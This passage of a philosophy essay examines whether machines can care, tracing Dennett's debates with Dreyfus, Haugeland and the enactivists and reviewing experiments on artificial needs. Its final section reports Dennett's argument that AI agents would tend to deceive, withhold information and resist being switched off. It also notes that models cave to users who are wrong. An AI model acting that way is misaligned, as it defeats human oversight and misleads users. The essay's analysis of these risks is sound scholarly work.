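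Dreyfus's conclusion was narrower than his reputation suggests. He admitted that nobody had proved this kind of AI impossible, and he welcomed neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following a programmer's rules. By 2007, he saw promise in the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's model of the brain, which he called compatible with physics. He thus left open whether a machine could have needs, but he denied that telling a machine about needs would give it the benefit of having them.

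In the 1990s Dennett joined the roboticist Rodney Brooks in a project at MIT that tried to build a machine of the sort in dispute, a humanoid robot called Cog. Brooks's earlier, insect-like robots kept no internal model of the room and instead rechecked their sensors whenever they needed information. Dreyfus considered this an important advance, but objected that the robots responded only to a few fixed features, so they never had to work out what had become relevant.

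Dreyfus said that Cog achieved none of its goals and ended up in a museum. Dennett told him the project had been making progress, but slowly, and had run short of graduate students. Dreyfus replied that the students would have stayed if there had been any progress. He thought Dennett and Brooks had assumed that human intelligence is just a lot more of what insects have. His brother compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon.

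In 1997, Brooks himself began to wonder whether living systems have something in the way their parts interact that "is completely missing from our artificial systems". Dennett's later claim that neurons compete for resources is one possible answer. But the plans for Cog also count against the idea that Dennett learned about needs from his critics. In 1994 he had already listed "self-protective, self-regulatory" activities among the things the robot would do. He thought a humanoid robot should look after itself and expected engineers to be able to make it do so.

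### What Haugeland thought was at risk

Dreyfus was mainly asking how anyone copes with an open situation, while Haugeland asked what it takes to understand one. According to the Lancaster University notes on Haugeland's essay, he built up to his answer through examples. In "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet", we know by common sense that the raincoat was wet, not the bathtub. In a longer example, Khoja sees the moon at the bottom of a well and tries to fish it out. His hook catches on a rock and then breaks loose, and he falls on his back. He sees the moon in the sky again and is proud of having put it back.

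Following this story requires keeping track of what Khoja believes at each point, which a well-informed program might manage. Understanding his pride is harder because, like understanding the embarrassment in the story of the rat, it requires the sense of self that Haugeland thought computers lack. A listener who had never wanted credit for anything could report what Khoja did and still miss why it is funny.

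In later essays, Haugeland shifted his focus from pride and embarrassment to commitment. To play chess, you have to insist on its rules. If your opponent's bishop turns up on a square it could not have reached, you stop the game and find out what happened. Scientists likewise have to insist that their results fit their theories. A chemist who gets a result that her theory rules out will check the apparatus and then the calculations. If the result persists, she may have to abandon the theory, along with work that she has built her life around. Haugeland thought that her claims are really about the world because she is prepared to give them up if the evidence contradicts them, even if she loses that work.

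Haugeland's account requires that a person who understands have something at risk, but not necessarily their life. A chemist who was backed up every week could still lose a theory, so this requirement is quite different from the mortality that Dennett's robots lacked.

Lemelin also contrasts additive theories of understanding with transformative ones. On an additive theory, you start with a system that processes language and add concern as another component. On a transformative theory, concern changes what the rest of the system is doing, so you can't add it at the end. Lemelin reads Haugeland as a critic of additive theories. Dennett's later view isn't additive either, since he located the struggle for resources in the neurons that do all the brain's work rather than in a separate caring module. In this respect he did move towards Haugeland.

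Terry Winograd, an admirer of Dreyfus, also anticipated the contract argument. He wrote SHRDLU, a well-known early program that moved simulated blocks in response to English commands, but later lost faith in that kind of AI. In a 1986 book, he and Fernando Flores argued that we treat other people as "responsible beings" and not merely as "rational beings". *Creativity And Commitment*, a set of Rutgers University lecture notes, quotes the passage. Winograd and Flores held that a computer could pass on its designers' commitments but could never make one itself. Dennett's argument is less sweeping, since it rests on AI systems being invulnerable, which engineers could change.

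### Living things that have to keep themselves going

A third group of critics, the enactivists, start with living cells rather than people. Varela, a Chilean neurobiologist, and his teacher Humberto Maturana called what a cell does "autopoiesis", or self-production. The cell's chemistry makes a membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals close enough together to go on reacting. Deacon's self-repairing capsule is a related idea.

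Varela and his followers later combined it with the work of Hans Jonas, a philosopher who had studied with Heidegger. Jonas pointed out that a stone continues to exist if it does nothing, while an organism ceases to exist unless it keeps taking in new matter and getting rid of old. He concluded that an organism is concerned with its own existence in a way that a stone can't be. The enactivists call an existence that depends on this constant activity precarious.

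They use this to explain how anything comes to have meaning. Sugar is just a molecule until a bacterium needs it, and then it is food. Thompson (2011), in *Living Ways of Sense Making*, describes living beings as "sense-making beings" that bring forth significance as they deal with their surroundings. Ezequiel Di Paolo saw a gap in this account. A cell that merely produces itself is either alive or dead, so it is hard to see how anything could be slightly bad for it. He added that the organism must be able to regulate itself in response to its surroundings, so that it can respond when things get worse, before the situation becomes fatal. Di Paolo, Rohde and De Jaegher count sense-making among the core ideas of the enactive approach, along with autonomy, emergence, embodiment and experience.

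A robot vacuum cleaner that drives back to its charger when its battery runs low seems to do what the bacterium does. But if the robot doesn't get there in time, it stops with its parts intact, and someone can recharge it later. A bacterium that fails to find sugar soon disintegrates. For an enactivist, this is why the sugar matters to the bacterium and the charger doesn't matter to the robot.

The example also shows what is hard to accept about the theory. Most people doubt that anything matters to a bacterium in the way that a choking child matters to his father. The enactivist has to say that the father's kind of concern grows out of the bacterium's. Thompson calls this the deep continuity of life and mind. Wheeler (2011), in *Mind in Life or Life in Mind?*, quotes the thesis as saying that life and mind "share a set of basic organizational principles". A functionalist could readily accept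 this wording, because functionalists study organisation.

### Dennett declines to tango

Thompson and Dennett knew each other well. In 1990 and 1991, Thompson worked at Dennett's centre at Tufts while finishing *The Embodied Mind* with Varela and Eleanor Rosch. Dennett was then teaching a seminar from the manuscript of *Consciousness Explained*. Twenty years later, the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* devoted a special issue to Thompson's *Mind in Life*, and Dennett contributed a commentary called "Shall we tango? No, but thanks for asking".

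In *Shall we tango?*, Dennett (2011) called the ideas in Thompson's book "often truly excellent" and regarded them as useful corrections to oversimplified textbooks. He denied that they were a revolution, because reformers, including himself, had already made the necessary corrections. But he also asked whether these concessions might be "mere lip service", with the reformers "papering over the cracks". Readers who think that Dennett conceded the phenomenologists' point would say that they were.

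Dennett's more specific refusals appear in Thompson's *Reply to Commentaries* (2011). Dennett thought autopoiesis was little more than a deeper version of the old theory that cells are the basic units of life, and virtually the same as the chemoton, a model of the simplest living system by the Hungarian chemist Tibor Gánti. He said it predicted nothing new. Thompson replied that the old theory leaves out how a cell's organisation makes it an individual, and he cited chemists who had used autopoiesis to design self-producing droplets. Thompson has the stronger argument on this point, although an idea that helps people make droplets might still do little to explain minds.

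The dispute about agency bears more directly on caring. Dennett wrote that the enactivists' idea of autonomy "is not required for the sense of sense-making", and he insisted that even large molecules can be agents. He gave the example of motor proteins, "little porters" that haul cargo along fibres inside a cell. Thompson answered that if any orderly behaviour counts as agency, the planets are agents too. He set out three conditions, which he took from work by Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues:

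1. An agent produces and maintains its own organisation.
2. It is the active source of its dealings with its surroundings, which it adjusts on the basis of what is going on inside it.
3. Its own activity sets the standards by which those dealings go well or badly.

A bacterium swimming towards food meets all three conditions. A motor protein fails the first, because the cell builds and replaces it, and the hauling it does doesn't keep it in existence.

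Dennett later remarked that each neuron is a little agent with an agenda. Coming from Thompson, this would mean that neurons have something at stake. But Dennett had already called a protein an agent, so he could call a neuron one without conceding much. His 2020 essay with Levin, *How to understand cells, tissues and organisms as agents with agendas*, fits the same pattern.

Thompson also accused Dennett of a kind of Cartesian dualism that treats the mind as something that could leave the body behind. Dennett had written in 1991 that if you are the program running on your brain, you could in principle "survive the death of your body", as a program survives the destruction of a computer. Dennett saw nothing wrong with distinguishing software from hardware.

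Dennett's 2019 argument about dismantling robots relied on the same idea, but his argument about neurons makes that idea harder to apply to people. If a person's caring depends on how her neurons compete for chemicals, a copy of her has to reproduce that competition too, and "program" becomes a rather misleading word for everything being copied.

Dennett and Thompson disagreed about machines less than their tone suggests. Dennett said that AI systems could be designed to "muck about in the world and devise their own categories". Thompson agreed that this was possible in principle, so he didn't claim that only natural organisms could find meaning in the world. But he thought engineers would have to make the systems autonomous in his demanding sense, and Dennett rejected that condition.

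The timing counts against the view that Dennett simply gave in. He published his argument about neurons competing for resources in 2008 and refused Thompson's proviso in 2011. The opposite order would have suggested that he had changed his mind. Instead, he held both views at once, and evidently didn't think the argument about neurons committed him to the phenomenologists' position, though he might have been wrong about that.

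### What Dennett took back

The case for a concession rests partly on Dennett's own words. At the start of his 2013 Edge talk, he said he was trying to undo a mistake in his homuncular functionalism. The mistake mattered because he had used homuncular functionalism to answer critics who said that computers couldn't really understand anything.

Dennett was also unusually open about Deacon's influence. In his review of Deacon's book, he described the rethinking it had prompted as a shift towards the Romantic side. His list of Romantics included Maturana, Varela, Thompson and Haugeland. The blog Omniorthogonal called the shift "a pretty big deal" from someone so closely identified with straightforward materialism.

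The list as a whole is weaker evidence than it looks. Dennett still counted himself on the Enlightenment side. His Romantics also included Rupert Sheldrake, who believes in telepathy, and Fodor, who disliked Deacon's book, so moving towards the Romantics could mean almost anything. Dennett put Gánti on the Enlightenment side, although he had said two years earlier that Gánti's theory was virtually the same as Maturana and Varela's. He evidently thought you could take the organisation of living cells seriously without becoming a Romantic.

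Haugeland complained that computers don't give a damn, and in 2008 Dennett granted that there was something in this. Dennett often called other people's intuitions muddled, and he would have said so here if he had thought the complaint was just a muddle. But Haugeland would have thought Dennett's explanation answered a different question, because it describes how neurons, which can't be embarrassed, get their energy, and leaves out commitment.

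Dennett admitted that he had been wrong about the parts of the mind and that his critics had noticed a real difference between brains and computers. But he didn't say they had explained the difference correctly, and he still called the brain a kind of computer.

### "Dennett recants"

In March 2017, soon after *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* came out, the blog Conscious Entities published a post called "Dennett recants". Its author was surprised that none of the reviews he had seen mentioned what he considered a startling change of heart. His argument goes roughly like this:

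1. Dennett's homuncular functionalism worked only because its simplest helpers did something that a machine could compute.
2. He now believes that neurons don't work like computers, because they are living cells with needs and aims of their own.
3. Those needs may give each neuron a tiny, primitive version of being directed at something, or "nano-intentionality", which provides a basis for human thought.
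4. Computation by itself involves no metabolism and no such needs.
5. So computation alone cannot give rise to a conscious mind.

If this is right, Dennett gave up the central claim of strong AI while still saying he believed it. The post's author doubted that Dennett saw how much followed from his new view. He noted, for instance, that Dennett's book denied that the brain was a digital computer but still described the stream of consciousness as passing through a "Von Neumann bottleneck", a term from digital computer design.

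Dennett's solution was to simulate an entire brain, including every quirk of every neuron. Conscious Entities replied that a simulation always leaves something out, and if biology matters this much, we could never be sure that the omission was unimportant. One reader answered that explanations always leave something out too, and nobody concludes that they all fail. Another suggested that the quirks of individual neurons might average out over millions of cells. Under Dennett's functionalism, an omission matters only if it changes something the system does, and researchers could look for such changes by comparing the simulation with a brain.

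The better objection to simulation is that even a perfect simulation might not have needs. A simulated drought leaves real fields green, and a simulated neuron that runs short of simulated glucose may not be short of anything. But some simulated processes really do happen. A computer that simulates another computer adding two numbers really does add them. Step 4 assumes that needing something is like a drought and not like addition. An enactivist can argue for this on the grounds that the simulated neuron's failure doesn't threaten the hardware it runs on. Dennett would answer that the neuron can lose its influence on the rest of the simulation, and that this is the kind of loss he meant.

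Dennett also still held that a machine could replace a single neuron. Thompson and Cosmelli (2011), in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, suggest why replacing a whole brain might be harder than repeating that step. They argue that any vat able to keep a disembodied brain having normal experiences would amount to a substitute body. On their view, consciousness requires a living body and not just the right brain activity. Dennett could grant that a simulated brain would need at least a simulated body, since he had wanted Cog to have a real one, but he would not grant that the body has to be alive.

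The novelist Scott Bakker, who writes about the philosophy of mind, defended Dennett in the comments on the blog Conscious Entities. He pointed out that for Dennett, calling something a computer had always been a way of interpreting it. Saying that neurons don't work like the parts of a laptop leaves open what sort of computing a brain does. But he agreed with the blog that there was a problem here for functionalism, including Dennett's version.

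Bakker's defence makes Dennett consistent. But if a computer is anything we can usefully interpret as computing, then "the brain is a kind of computer" no longer answers Dreyfus, who was attacking programs made of facts and rules. Dennett could still call the brain a computer and have given up most of what Dreyfus objected to.

Step 2 also helps Dennett more than the post suggests. As another commenter noted, if neurons have aims only in the sense that an amoeba does, then neurons are the simplest helpers, and the method of dividing the mind still works. It stops at living cells instead of switches. You can then ask how the cell's machinery produces its aims, and Dennett thought that question had a mechanical answer too.

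### What a machine would have to stand behind

Phenomenologists have continued to develop Haugeland's version of the complaint. Rousse (2026), in *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, begins by separating experience from reflective self-consciousness, which people often conflate. Experience includes what it is like to taste coffee, while reflective self-consciousness is his term for the ability to make up your own mind and answer for the result.

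Suppose you see a dark sky, smell rain and watch the owner of a food truck pull down the window. You judge that the truck is closed. If the sky clears and the window opens again, you ought to take the judgement back. Rousse has no doubt that a cat has experiences, and a cat that runs to the kitchen when it hears a tin opener expects food. But the cat can't ask whether the sound was good evidence, and nobody asks it to justify its expectation.

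He then lists what a machine would need in order to be answerable for its beliefs:

1. It would have to store what it asserts as commitments that last from one conversation to the next, and treat them as positions it has taken.
2. It would have to notice when new evidence conflicts with those commitments, or when they conflict with one another.
3. It would need its own motivation to get things right, so that it resolved a conflict because one of its claims was false and not because users like a smooth answer.
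4. It would have to revise its commitments when the world showed that they were mistaken, without waiting for engineers to retrain it.

Rousse uses Haugeland's phrase "giving a damn" for this kind of answerability, and he argues that current language models lack it. He allows that the list could serve as design targets and mentions existing research relevant to several of them. But he says that even a machine that met them all would not be a responsible agent unless people also recognised it as one. Dennett said the same about the status of moral agent.

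Engineers could build the first two items fairly directly, and the fourth looks like a hard but ordinary technical problem. The third contains most of what phenomenologists mean by mattering. It is hard to say how we could distinguish a machine that wants the truth from one trained to behave, in every situation, as if it did. Dennett would deny that there is a difference. On his view, a machine cares about the truth if treating it as caring picks out a stable pattern in everything it does, including what it gives up to be right.

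Rousse's own position is unsettled. He says that a machine with all the abilities needed for moral agency but no experiences could not give a damn, because it would lack "experiential skin in the game". Earlier he had used that phrase for a set of abilities, but now it requires experience too. If the abilities are enough, a functionalist can accept the whole account and start trying to build a machine that has them. If experience is also necessary, what the machine can do won't settle whether it cares, unless experience itself consists of such abilities, as Dennett had always maintained.

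## Where the two readings differ and what evidence bears on them

One reading of Dennett's late work is that he conceded what the phenomenologists had said about computers. The other is that he applied his own functionalism to a fact about brains that he had overlooked. Most of his sentences fit both readings, so quoting more of them won't settle much. But the readings differ on what caring is for, what kind of need can support it, and whether the parts of a mind must have needs as well as the whole. Experiments now bear on some of these questions.

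### What caring is needed for

Dreyfus thought that people can pick out what is relevant in an open situation because they have needs. If he was right, a machine without needs should do badly whenever nobody has told it what is relevant. In his contract argument, Dennett makes having something to lose a condition of responsibility, but he sets no limit on how clever a machine with nothing to lose could be. The motto "smart tools" implies that something can be smart with nothing at stake, whereas Dreyfus would have expected such tools to stay narrow.

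We can test this on AI systems that nobody designed to have needs. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, is unusually well suited to this. It consists of small video games without instructions. A player has to find out by trial and error what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it, and whether, for example, a coloured block is a wall, a key or decoration. The score depends partly on how many moves the player needs compared with a person. People can solve all the games.

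The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best AI systems scored below 1% when the benchmark came out in March. An admirer of Dreyfus could have cited those scores as confirmation of his view, so it would be unfair to dismiss the test when models do better.

Higher scores are evidence against Dreyfus's view if they come from better training or from software that manages a model's context, because neither gives the model anything to lose.

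A phenomenologist could reply that any such skill is borrowed from people. Language models learn from an enormous amount of text by people with bodies and needs, who mostly mention what matters to them. A model trained on this text may pick up our sense of relevance without having one of its own. That is plausible, but it undermines much of Dreyfus's case. He thought it hopeless to write down everything a program would need to know about being human. If people had in effect already written down enough of it, a system can benefit from human needs without having them.

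A phenomenologist could also point out that a game is not an open situation, because its designer has made sure that there is a goal, that a few actions will reach it, and that the clues are on the screen. By contrast, a nursing home resident who refuses lunch may be full, offended or having a stroke, and nobody has made sure that there are clues to tell which.

In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) develop this thought with ideas from Heidegger. They say AI systems must cope with the unexpected in eldercare, disaster response and space missions. They think current systems do this poorly because they lack two conditions that all animals live under. The first is that an animal's senses, limbs and ways of choosing are part of the world, so the world can damage them. The second is that an animal drifts towards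 a state from which it can't recover unless it keeps acting.

They expect an agent in this position to keep its options open, as measured by "empowerment", roughly how much its actions can influence what happens next. A dead agent has zero empowerment because every action leads to the same result. An agent trying to keep its empowerment high for years has good reason to learn how the world works, since a trick that suits only one task will eventually fail.

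This explains why a mortal agent would want general knowledge, but other things could provide the same pressure. For example, training a model on ten thousand varied tasks also penalises tricks that work on only one. The paper proposes a framework for experiments but has no results showing that mortality helps.

Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, tried to make a learner vulnerable. Their neural network classified images of handwritten digits, and at intervals it could "ingest" the current digit. Digits from 5 to 9 raised its learning rate, which controls how much the network changes after each mistake, and digits from 0 to 4 lowered it. Before ingesting a digit, the network simulated the new learning rate on recent images, and it went ahead only if its accuracy improved. The researchers kept swapping the labels, so that pictures of a zero might start to count as nines.

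When the labels stayed the same, an ordinary network with a fixed learning rate was slightly more accurate than the vulnerable one. When two labels swapped about every hundred images, the ordinary network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the vulnerable network kept improving. The researchers credit this to the vulnerable network's "skin in the game".

Their pseudocode suggests a less interesting explanation, that the network does well because it checks a new learning rate before adopting it, and the digits only restrict which rates it can check. A network that could test a higher or lower rate at any time, without ingesting digits, would probably do at least as well. The danger is also smaller than it sounds, because in the pseudocode a digit's effect depends on the label the network gives it, not on the true label. The researchers compare the network to someone who must tell coffee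 from beer to regulate their own alertness, but under this rule, beer mistaken for coffee would have the effect of coffee.

None of this counts against Haugeland's claim, which was about understanding, not scores. But Rousse draws a testable prediction from it, that a system that cared about the truth would sometimes defend an answer against a user who challenged it without evidence. Current language models often give in even when they were right, and Rousse notes that training on human ratings encourages this by rewarding deference. But if deference comes from training, different training could reduce it, and a model that stood firm exactly when it should would pass his test without having acquired any needs.

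If systems without needs learn to do long, unscripted work, such as looking after a frail person at home, then Dennett was right to connect stakes with responsibility rather than intelligence. It would also be hard to say that he had conceded Dreyfus's point, since he would have been disagreeing with it. The evidence would favour Dreyfus only if progress on such work stalled, then resumed when the same system was given a vulnerable body with no other change to its training.

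### Whether the needs must be those of a living body

The digit experiment grew out of an earlier proposal for robots. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) start from homeostasis, the regulation that keeps a body's temperature, blood chemistry and other conditions within the range it needs to survive. They hold that feelings are how this regulation appears in a mind. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* explains their view that a robot has no need for feelings as long as people keep it powered, wired and cool. Dennett made a very similar point in 2008 about circuits that never risk starving, though he was discussing a computer's parts rather than a whole robot.

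Man and Damasio propose making robots easier to damage. A paper cut wouldn't affect how a metal robot works, but a robot made of soft material full of sensors could detect a cut that threatened its insides and start a repair. Deep learning could help it connect the damage with what it had just seen and heard. They hope such a robot would discover its basic goals by trying to stay intact, so programmers wouldn't have to supply them. They cite Jonas, Maturana and Varela, but they don't require the robot to be alive.

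A functionalist should welcome the proposal, because functionalism holds that any self-regulation is enough for a system to care, provided the system really loses something when it fails to regulate itself. An enactivist would predict that such a robot still won't care, because it doesn't produce and maintain its own body as a cell does.

So far, most of the experiments have used simulated bodies. A common method, which *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) describes, is to subtract an internal cost from the reward for the task:

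total reward = task reward − λ × internal cost

Here λ (lambda) sets how much the agent's condition counts. The stated aim is to keep success at the task from making up for internal collapse, but subtraction alone can't guarantee this. If λ is 1, delivering a parcel adds 10 and burning out a motor subtracts 4, the robot should burn out the motor to deliver the parcel. Animals, by contrast, don't usually accept suffocation in exchange for enough food.

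Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, asked whether agents with needs of their own would look after one another. One agent could fetch food and either eat it or pass it to a partner that was trapped out of reach. Its reward came from bringing its own energy back towards a set level. In one series of trials in a simulated corridor, it had to infer its partner's hunger from the partner's outward expressions:

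| What the agent with food had | How long the pair lasted, on average |
|---|---|
| An estimate of its partner's hunger | 342 steps |
| Its partner's estimated hunger counting half as much as its own | 2,147 steps |
| Both | 2,812 steps |

Knowing that its partner was hungry made no difference to an agent unless the partner's hunger was also partly its own problem. This counts against the hope that vulnerable agents will come to care for others just by understanding them, but it isn't a fair test of the argument from empowerment. The run ended for both agents if either one's energy went too far out of range, yet the reward counted only changes in energy, so the agent received no penalty for the ending itself. Christov-Moore and colleagues distinguish this kind of ending, after which everything resets, from irreversible death.

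Chen and Chen (2026), in *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, built an agent that starts with 350 units of health and cannot regain any it loses. In each encounter, a simulated partner makes a request, which the agent can answer or refuse. In most cases it can also ask for protection. Answering uses up more health than refusing, but the partner may shield the agent from the rest of that round's damage. Some partners respond better to an appeal to the agent's vulnerability and others to an offer of exchange, so the agent has to learn when to use each.

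After 60 encounters, Chen and Chen took 200 of these agents and continued each one in three versions. In one version, damage accumulated until the agent died. In another, its health returned to the starting level after every round. In the third, its health never changed and it only collected points. They then repeated everything with 200 new agents.

Choosing the right kind of request raised the chance of protection by about 30 percentage points in all three versions, so the agents kept using what they had learned about persuasion whether or not they could die. Among agents that could die, those that used everything they had learned about tone and partner survived about one turn longer, out of a possible 40, than those that ignored these details.

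Chen and Chen also report that an agent's health influenced its choices more when damage lasted. The effect was tiny, shifting less than 2% of the probability from some actions to others. The design also nearly guaranteed it, because agents in the other two versions worked for a score that left health out and so had no reason to take it into account. The experiment shows clearly how lasting damage can enter an agent's decisions, but it gives little reason to think that the damage produced anything the programmers had not put there. The comparison also depended on saving each "mortal" agent and running it again several times, which Dennett would surely have noticed.

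One objection is that a programmed need is only a simulated one. The agent's health is a number that its programmers could have called "brightness" instead, and nothing gets hurt when it reaches zero. Man and colleagues make a similar criticism of earlier work, in which designers programmed a system to keep an arbitrary value within a range and labelled that value "homeostatic".

In *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026) defend their own agent against this objection. The agent must meet three needs to survive in a virtual world. They don't add these needs together, because an animal that is badly overheated and badly short of air can't make up for the lack of air by cooling down twice as much. The agent also has no direct access to its own body and has to infer its condition from limited signals, so it can be wrong about what it needs.

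Solms and colleagues propose a test that biologists use on animals. Zebrafish return to places where they have received drugs with no food value, which suggests that they like how the drugs feel. The agent would encounter a place whose signals used to predict that a need was about to be met but no longer do. Solms and colleagues predict that it will keep going back until the unmet need becomes too strong. They don't report having run the test, and they concede that passing it would prove little, since an unfeeling machine with a faulty sensor would go back too.

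Critics will say that the researchers have merely hijacked a reward signal that they programmed themselves. Solms and colleagues answer that human addiction also hijacks a reward signal, one that evolution programmed. They argue that insisting no program can produce a real need would make such a need "something spooky".

This answers the complaint that somebody programmed the need, but not the complaint that the agent has nothing real to lose. To assess the second complaint, a functionalist has to look at what the agent can no longer do when the need goes unmet, and the experiments differ on this. Chen and Chen's agent reasons just as well at 5 units of health as at 350. In one of Yoshida and Man's simulations, an agent with very low energy can't move until its partner feeds it. In the digit experiment, the need is the network's learning rate, which couldn't just be renamed "brightness" because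 a bad learning rate makes the network learn badly.

An enactivist can still say that the hardware was safe throughout. But some people who connect consciousness with life would use a different criterion. Solms and colleagues quote the neuroscientist Anil Seth in support of their view, because he allows that robots with bodies could have "real though non-biological forms of homeostasis". Seth was talking about robots with energy and physical structure to maintain, though, and their own agent has only a simulated body.

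Chen and Chen want to give their agent a low-risk physical body that can suffer some irreversible damage. Researchers could then run the same program in a real body and a simulated one, with matching signals about damage. If the physical robot came to protect itself in ways the simulated one never did, this would favour the phenomenologists, although a functionalist would first check for a signal the researchers had failed to match. If the two behaved alike, that would support the functionalist view that the organisation is what matters. An enactivist could accept that result and say that neither of them cares, but would then have to say what other sign of caring to look for.

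### Whether the parts must care

Phenomenologists ask whether things matter to a person or an organism. Dennett's needs argument starts instead with neurons, and *Desire homuncularism* turns this into a requirement that a system's parts care before the whole can.

Two hypothetical warehouse robots have the same sensors and hardware, and both must keep their batteries charged, their motors cool and their grippers intact. In the salaried robot, every module gets processor time however well it performs, and a central program weighs the robot's needs. In the market robot, modules must earn credits for processor time by giving advice that leads to good results. Engineers adjust the robots until they behave the same on an ordinary day.

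The agent that Solms and colleagues describe resembles the salaried robot because a single calculation determines what it does, even though it keeps its needs separate. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points to a design somewhat closer to the market robot, in which independent sub-agents each learn to meet one need and compete to choose the next action. According to the title of the study that introduced this design, "multiple selves" help agents explore and adapt. But the sub-agents compete to meet the whole agent's needs, not for their own survival.

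The two warehouse robots should behave differently when something goes wrong. If the camera breaks, the market robot's vision module stops earning credits, and the touch module can buy the processor time that vision was using. The salaried robot keeps giving its vision module a full share of processor time, even though the module has no working camera. The market robot should also have its own kind of breakdown. A module that earns credits whenever the robot recharges might keep sending it back to the charger with the battery nearly full. Dennett thought competition among neurons made people prone to obsessions, and this would be a simple version of one.

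Engineers could probably remove these differences by giving the salaried robot a better scheduler that takes processor time away from modules that are no longer useful. If the two robots then behaved alike after every injury and in every new situation, Dennett, as a functionalist, would have little reason to say that only one of them cared. A defender of needy parts could reply, as with the replaced neurons, that the new scheduler had given the salaried robot's modules needs too. But then such needs would be easy to program.

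If central programs could match the market robot only by reproducing its competition in this way, that would favour Dennett's own account of how a system comes to care. No phenomenologist had predicted that result, so it would be odd to call it a concession to them. If ordinary central programs did just as well when engineers damaged the robots, moved them or tried to fool them, competition among neurons would be only one way to build a system that cares. Dennett's explanation of why computers don't have to care would then lose most of its force. He would be left with the claim that nothing is at stake for the computer as a whole, which is much closer to what Jonas and Haugeland had already said.

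## Why Dennett wanted tools and not colleagues

Dennett thought engineers shouldn't build a machine that cared how things turned out, even if they could. He gave several reasons, mostly in talks and short essays. Some are arguments against building conscious machines, others are arguments against building autonomous ones, and one is a warning about machines that are neither.

### Possible, but not worth building

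In a March 2019 debate with the philosopher David Chalmers, transcribed on Edge, Dennett compared many imagined AI projects to a bridge across the Atlantic, which is possible in principle but would be a foolish waste of money. Dennett (2019) wrote in *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?*, the WIRED excerpt from his chapter, that we already have "a surfeit of natural conscious agents", enough to do any job that should be reserved for conscious agents.

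A surfeit of people makes conscious machines unnecessary, but not wrong to build. And people may be in short supply for one job Dennett discussed, elder care. He told the audience that he expected it to become the major market for AI, because looking after people who can't look after themselves is not a good life for a human being. He disliked the prospect of millions of old people "settling for an artificial companion that is a fake". But if the trouble is that the companion is a fake, a genuinely conscious one would not have that fault, so he needed other reasons for not building it.

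One of Dennett's reasons was danger. In Tufts Now's *Our Brains, Our Selves*, he said that artificial colleagues, if we really succeeded in making them, would be precisely as autonomous as we are, and "we are very dangerous." He allowed an exception if we could be sure that they would have the same opportunities as people to learn from culture how to behave and what to value. Most adults have had about eighteen years of correction from other people. A new robot would not have had this, and it would also lack the vulnerability that helps keep people honest. The exception suggests that Dennett objected more to giving machines autonomy before they were ready for it than to machine autonomy itself.

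In the debate, Dennett described two ways of making an autonomous system. Engineers could choose its goals and install them from the top down, like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, but he thought this was brittle and much harder than people suppose. Or they could let the system learn and evolve from the bottom up, in which case "we will not be in control". Companies now combine the two by training a model on huge amounts of data, then training it further towards the behaviour they want. The second stage gives them a good deal of influence, but it doesn't let them check what goals the model has ended up with.

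Dennett's remaining reason was about what we would owe the machines. He wrote in WIRED that tools have no rights and shouldn't have feelings that a clumsy user could hurt. He told the New York audience about a *Dilbert* cartoon in which a self-driving car asks its owner to call it Carl, because "self-driving car" is its slave name. Dilbert tells it to shut up and drive him to the market. We can avoid having to work out whether Dilbert has treated the car badly by not building cars that mind how they are treated. Chalmers agreed that what we owe AI systems depends on whether they are conscious, and said that if they are, we can't simply use them as tools.

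### Clueless machines with too much authority

In *The Singularity*, Dennett (2015) called the story of a takeover by superintelligent machines an urban legend. He complained that it distracts us from a much closer danger that needs no new technology. He feared "basically clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence".

Each step towards dependence on machines makes sense when you take it. You would be silly to do long sums on paper when you have a calculator, and a GPS has better information about the roads than you do. If a program diagnoses illnesses more reliably than any doctor, patients should have the benefit of it, and a doctor who overrules it risks a malpractice suit. So she stops overruling it, and after some years she may no longer be able to tell when she should. Dennett later compared this to how our primate ancestors lost the ability to make vitamin C,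 which most mammals still have, because they ate so much fruit. The loss did no harm until people went to sea for months without fresh fruit.

Some evidence now suggests that skills fade in this way. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors in Poland who examine the bowel for growths that can turn into cancer. After their clinics introduced an AI system that highlights suspicious spots, the share of examinations without the AI in which the doctors found a growth fell from about 28% to 22%. The researchers compared two periods and didn't assign doctors at random, so something else may explain part of the fall.

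People also credit machines with more understanding than the machines have. Dennett had seen this with Cog, the humanoid robot he worked on at MIT. He once took a teaching assistant to shake hands with it while its arm was clamped to a bench and not attached to its body. The arm moved so smoothly that she screamed "It's alive!" Some MIT students had already begun meeting to discuss their moral obligations to Cog, which Dennett thought was nowhere near conscious.

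This last worry does not favour tools over colleagues. A GPS, a diagnostic program and a clamped arm are all tools, and we overrate them and come to depend on them. A colleague that told you when it had reached the limits of its knowledge might even be safer. If Dennett wanted people to rely on smart tools, he had to explain how they could do so without handing over their judgement.

### Machines that propose and people who choose

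Dennett proposed a division of labour at a Santa Fe Institute workshop in March 2021. Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021), in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, report that he defined intelligence as the capacity to "know what to do when you don't know what to do". An intelligent agent often uses a rule of thumb, but it watches for signs that the rule is failing and then tries something else. For example, a driver who normally follows her GPS ignores it when the road ahead is under water.

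Dennett urged engineers against giving AI systems plenty of rules of thumb and letting them monitor themselves. He argued that agents have reasons to withhold information, to deceive and to secure their own autonomy, because these help with almost any goal. A system whose only goal is to win at chess will win more games if nobody can switch it off. So he proposed that AI systems generate candidate solutions and that people evaluate them and choose.

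The sociologist James Evans gave the workshop an example of how useful this can be. Researchers had found that a program trained on scientific papers could predict material properties that nobody had yet discovered. Millhouse and colleagues report that Evans improved the accuracy of such predictions by 100–300% by also taking into account which scientists had worked together. But there isn't much point in predicting what scientists are about to find anyway, so he tuned the system to look for promising ideas that people were unlikely to have, and it found some. Scientists still have to confirm the ideas it proposes.

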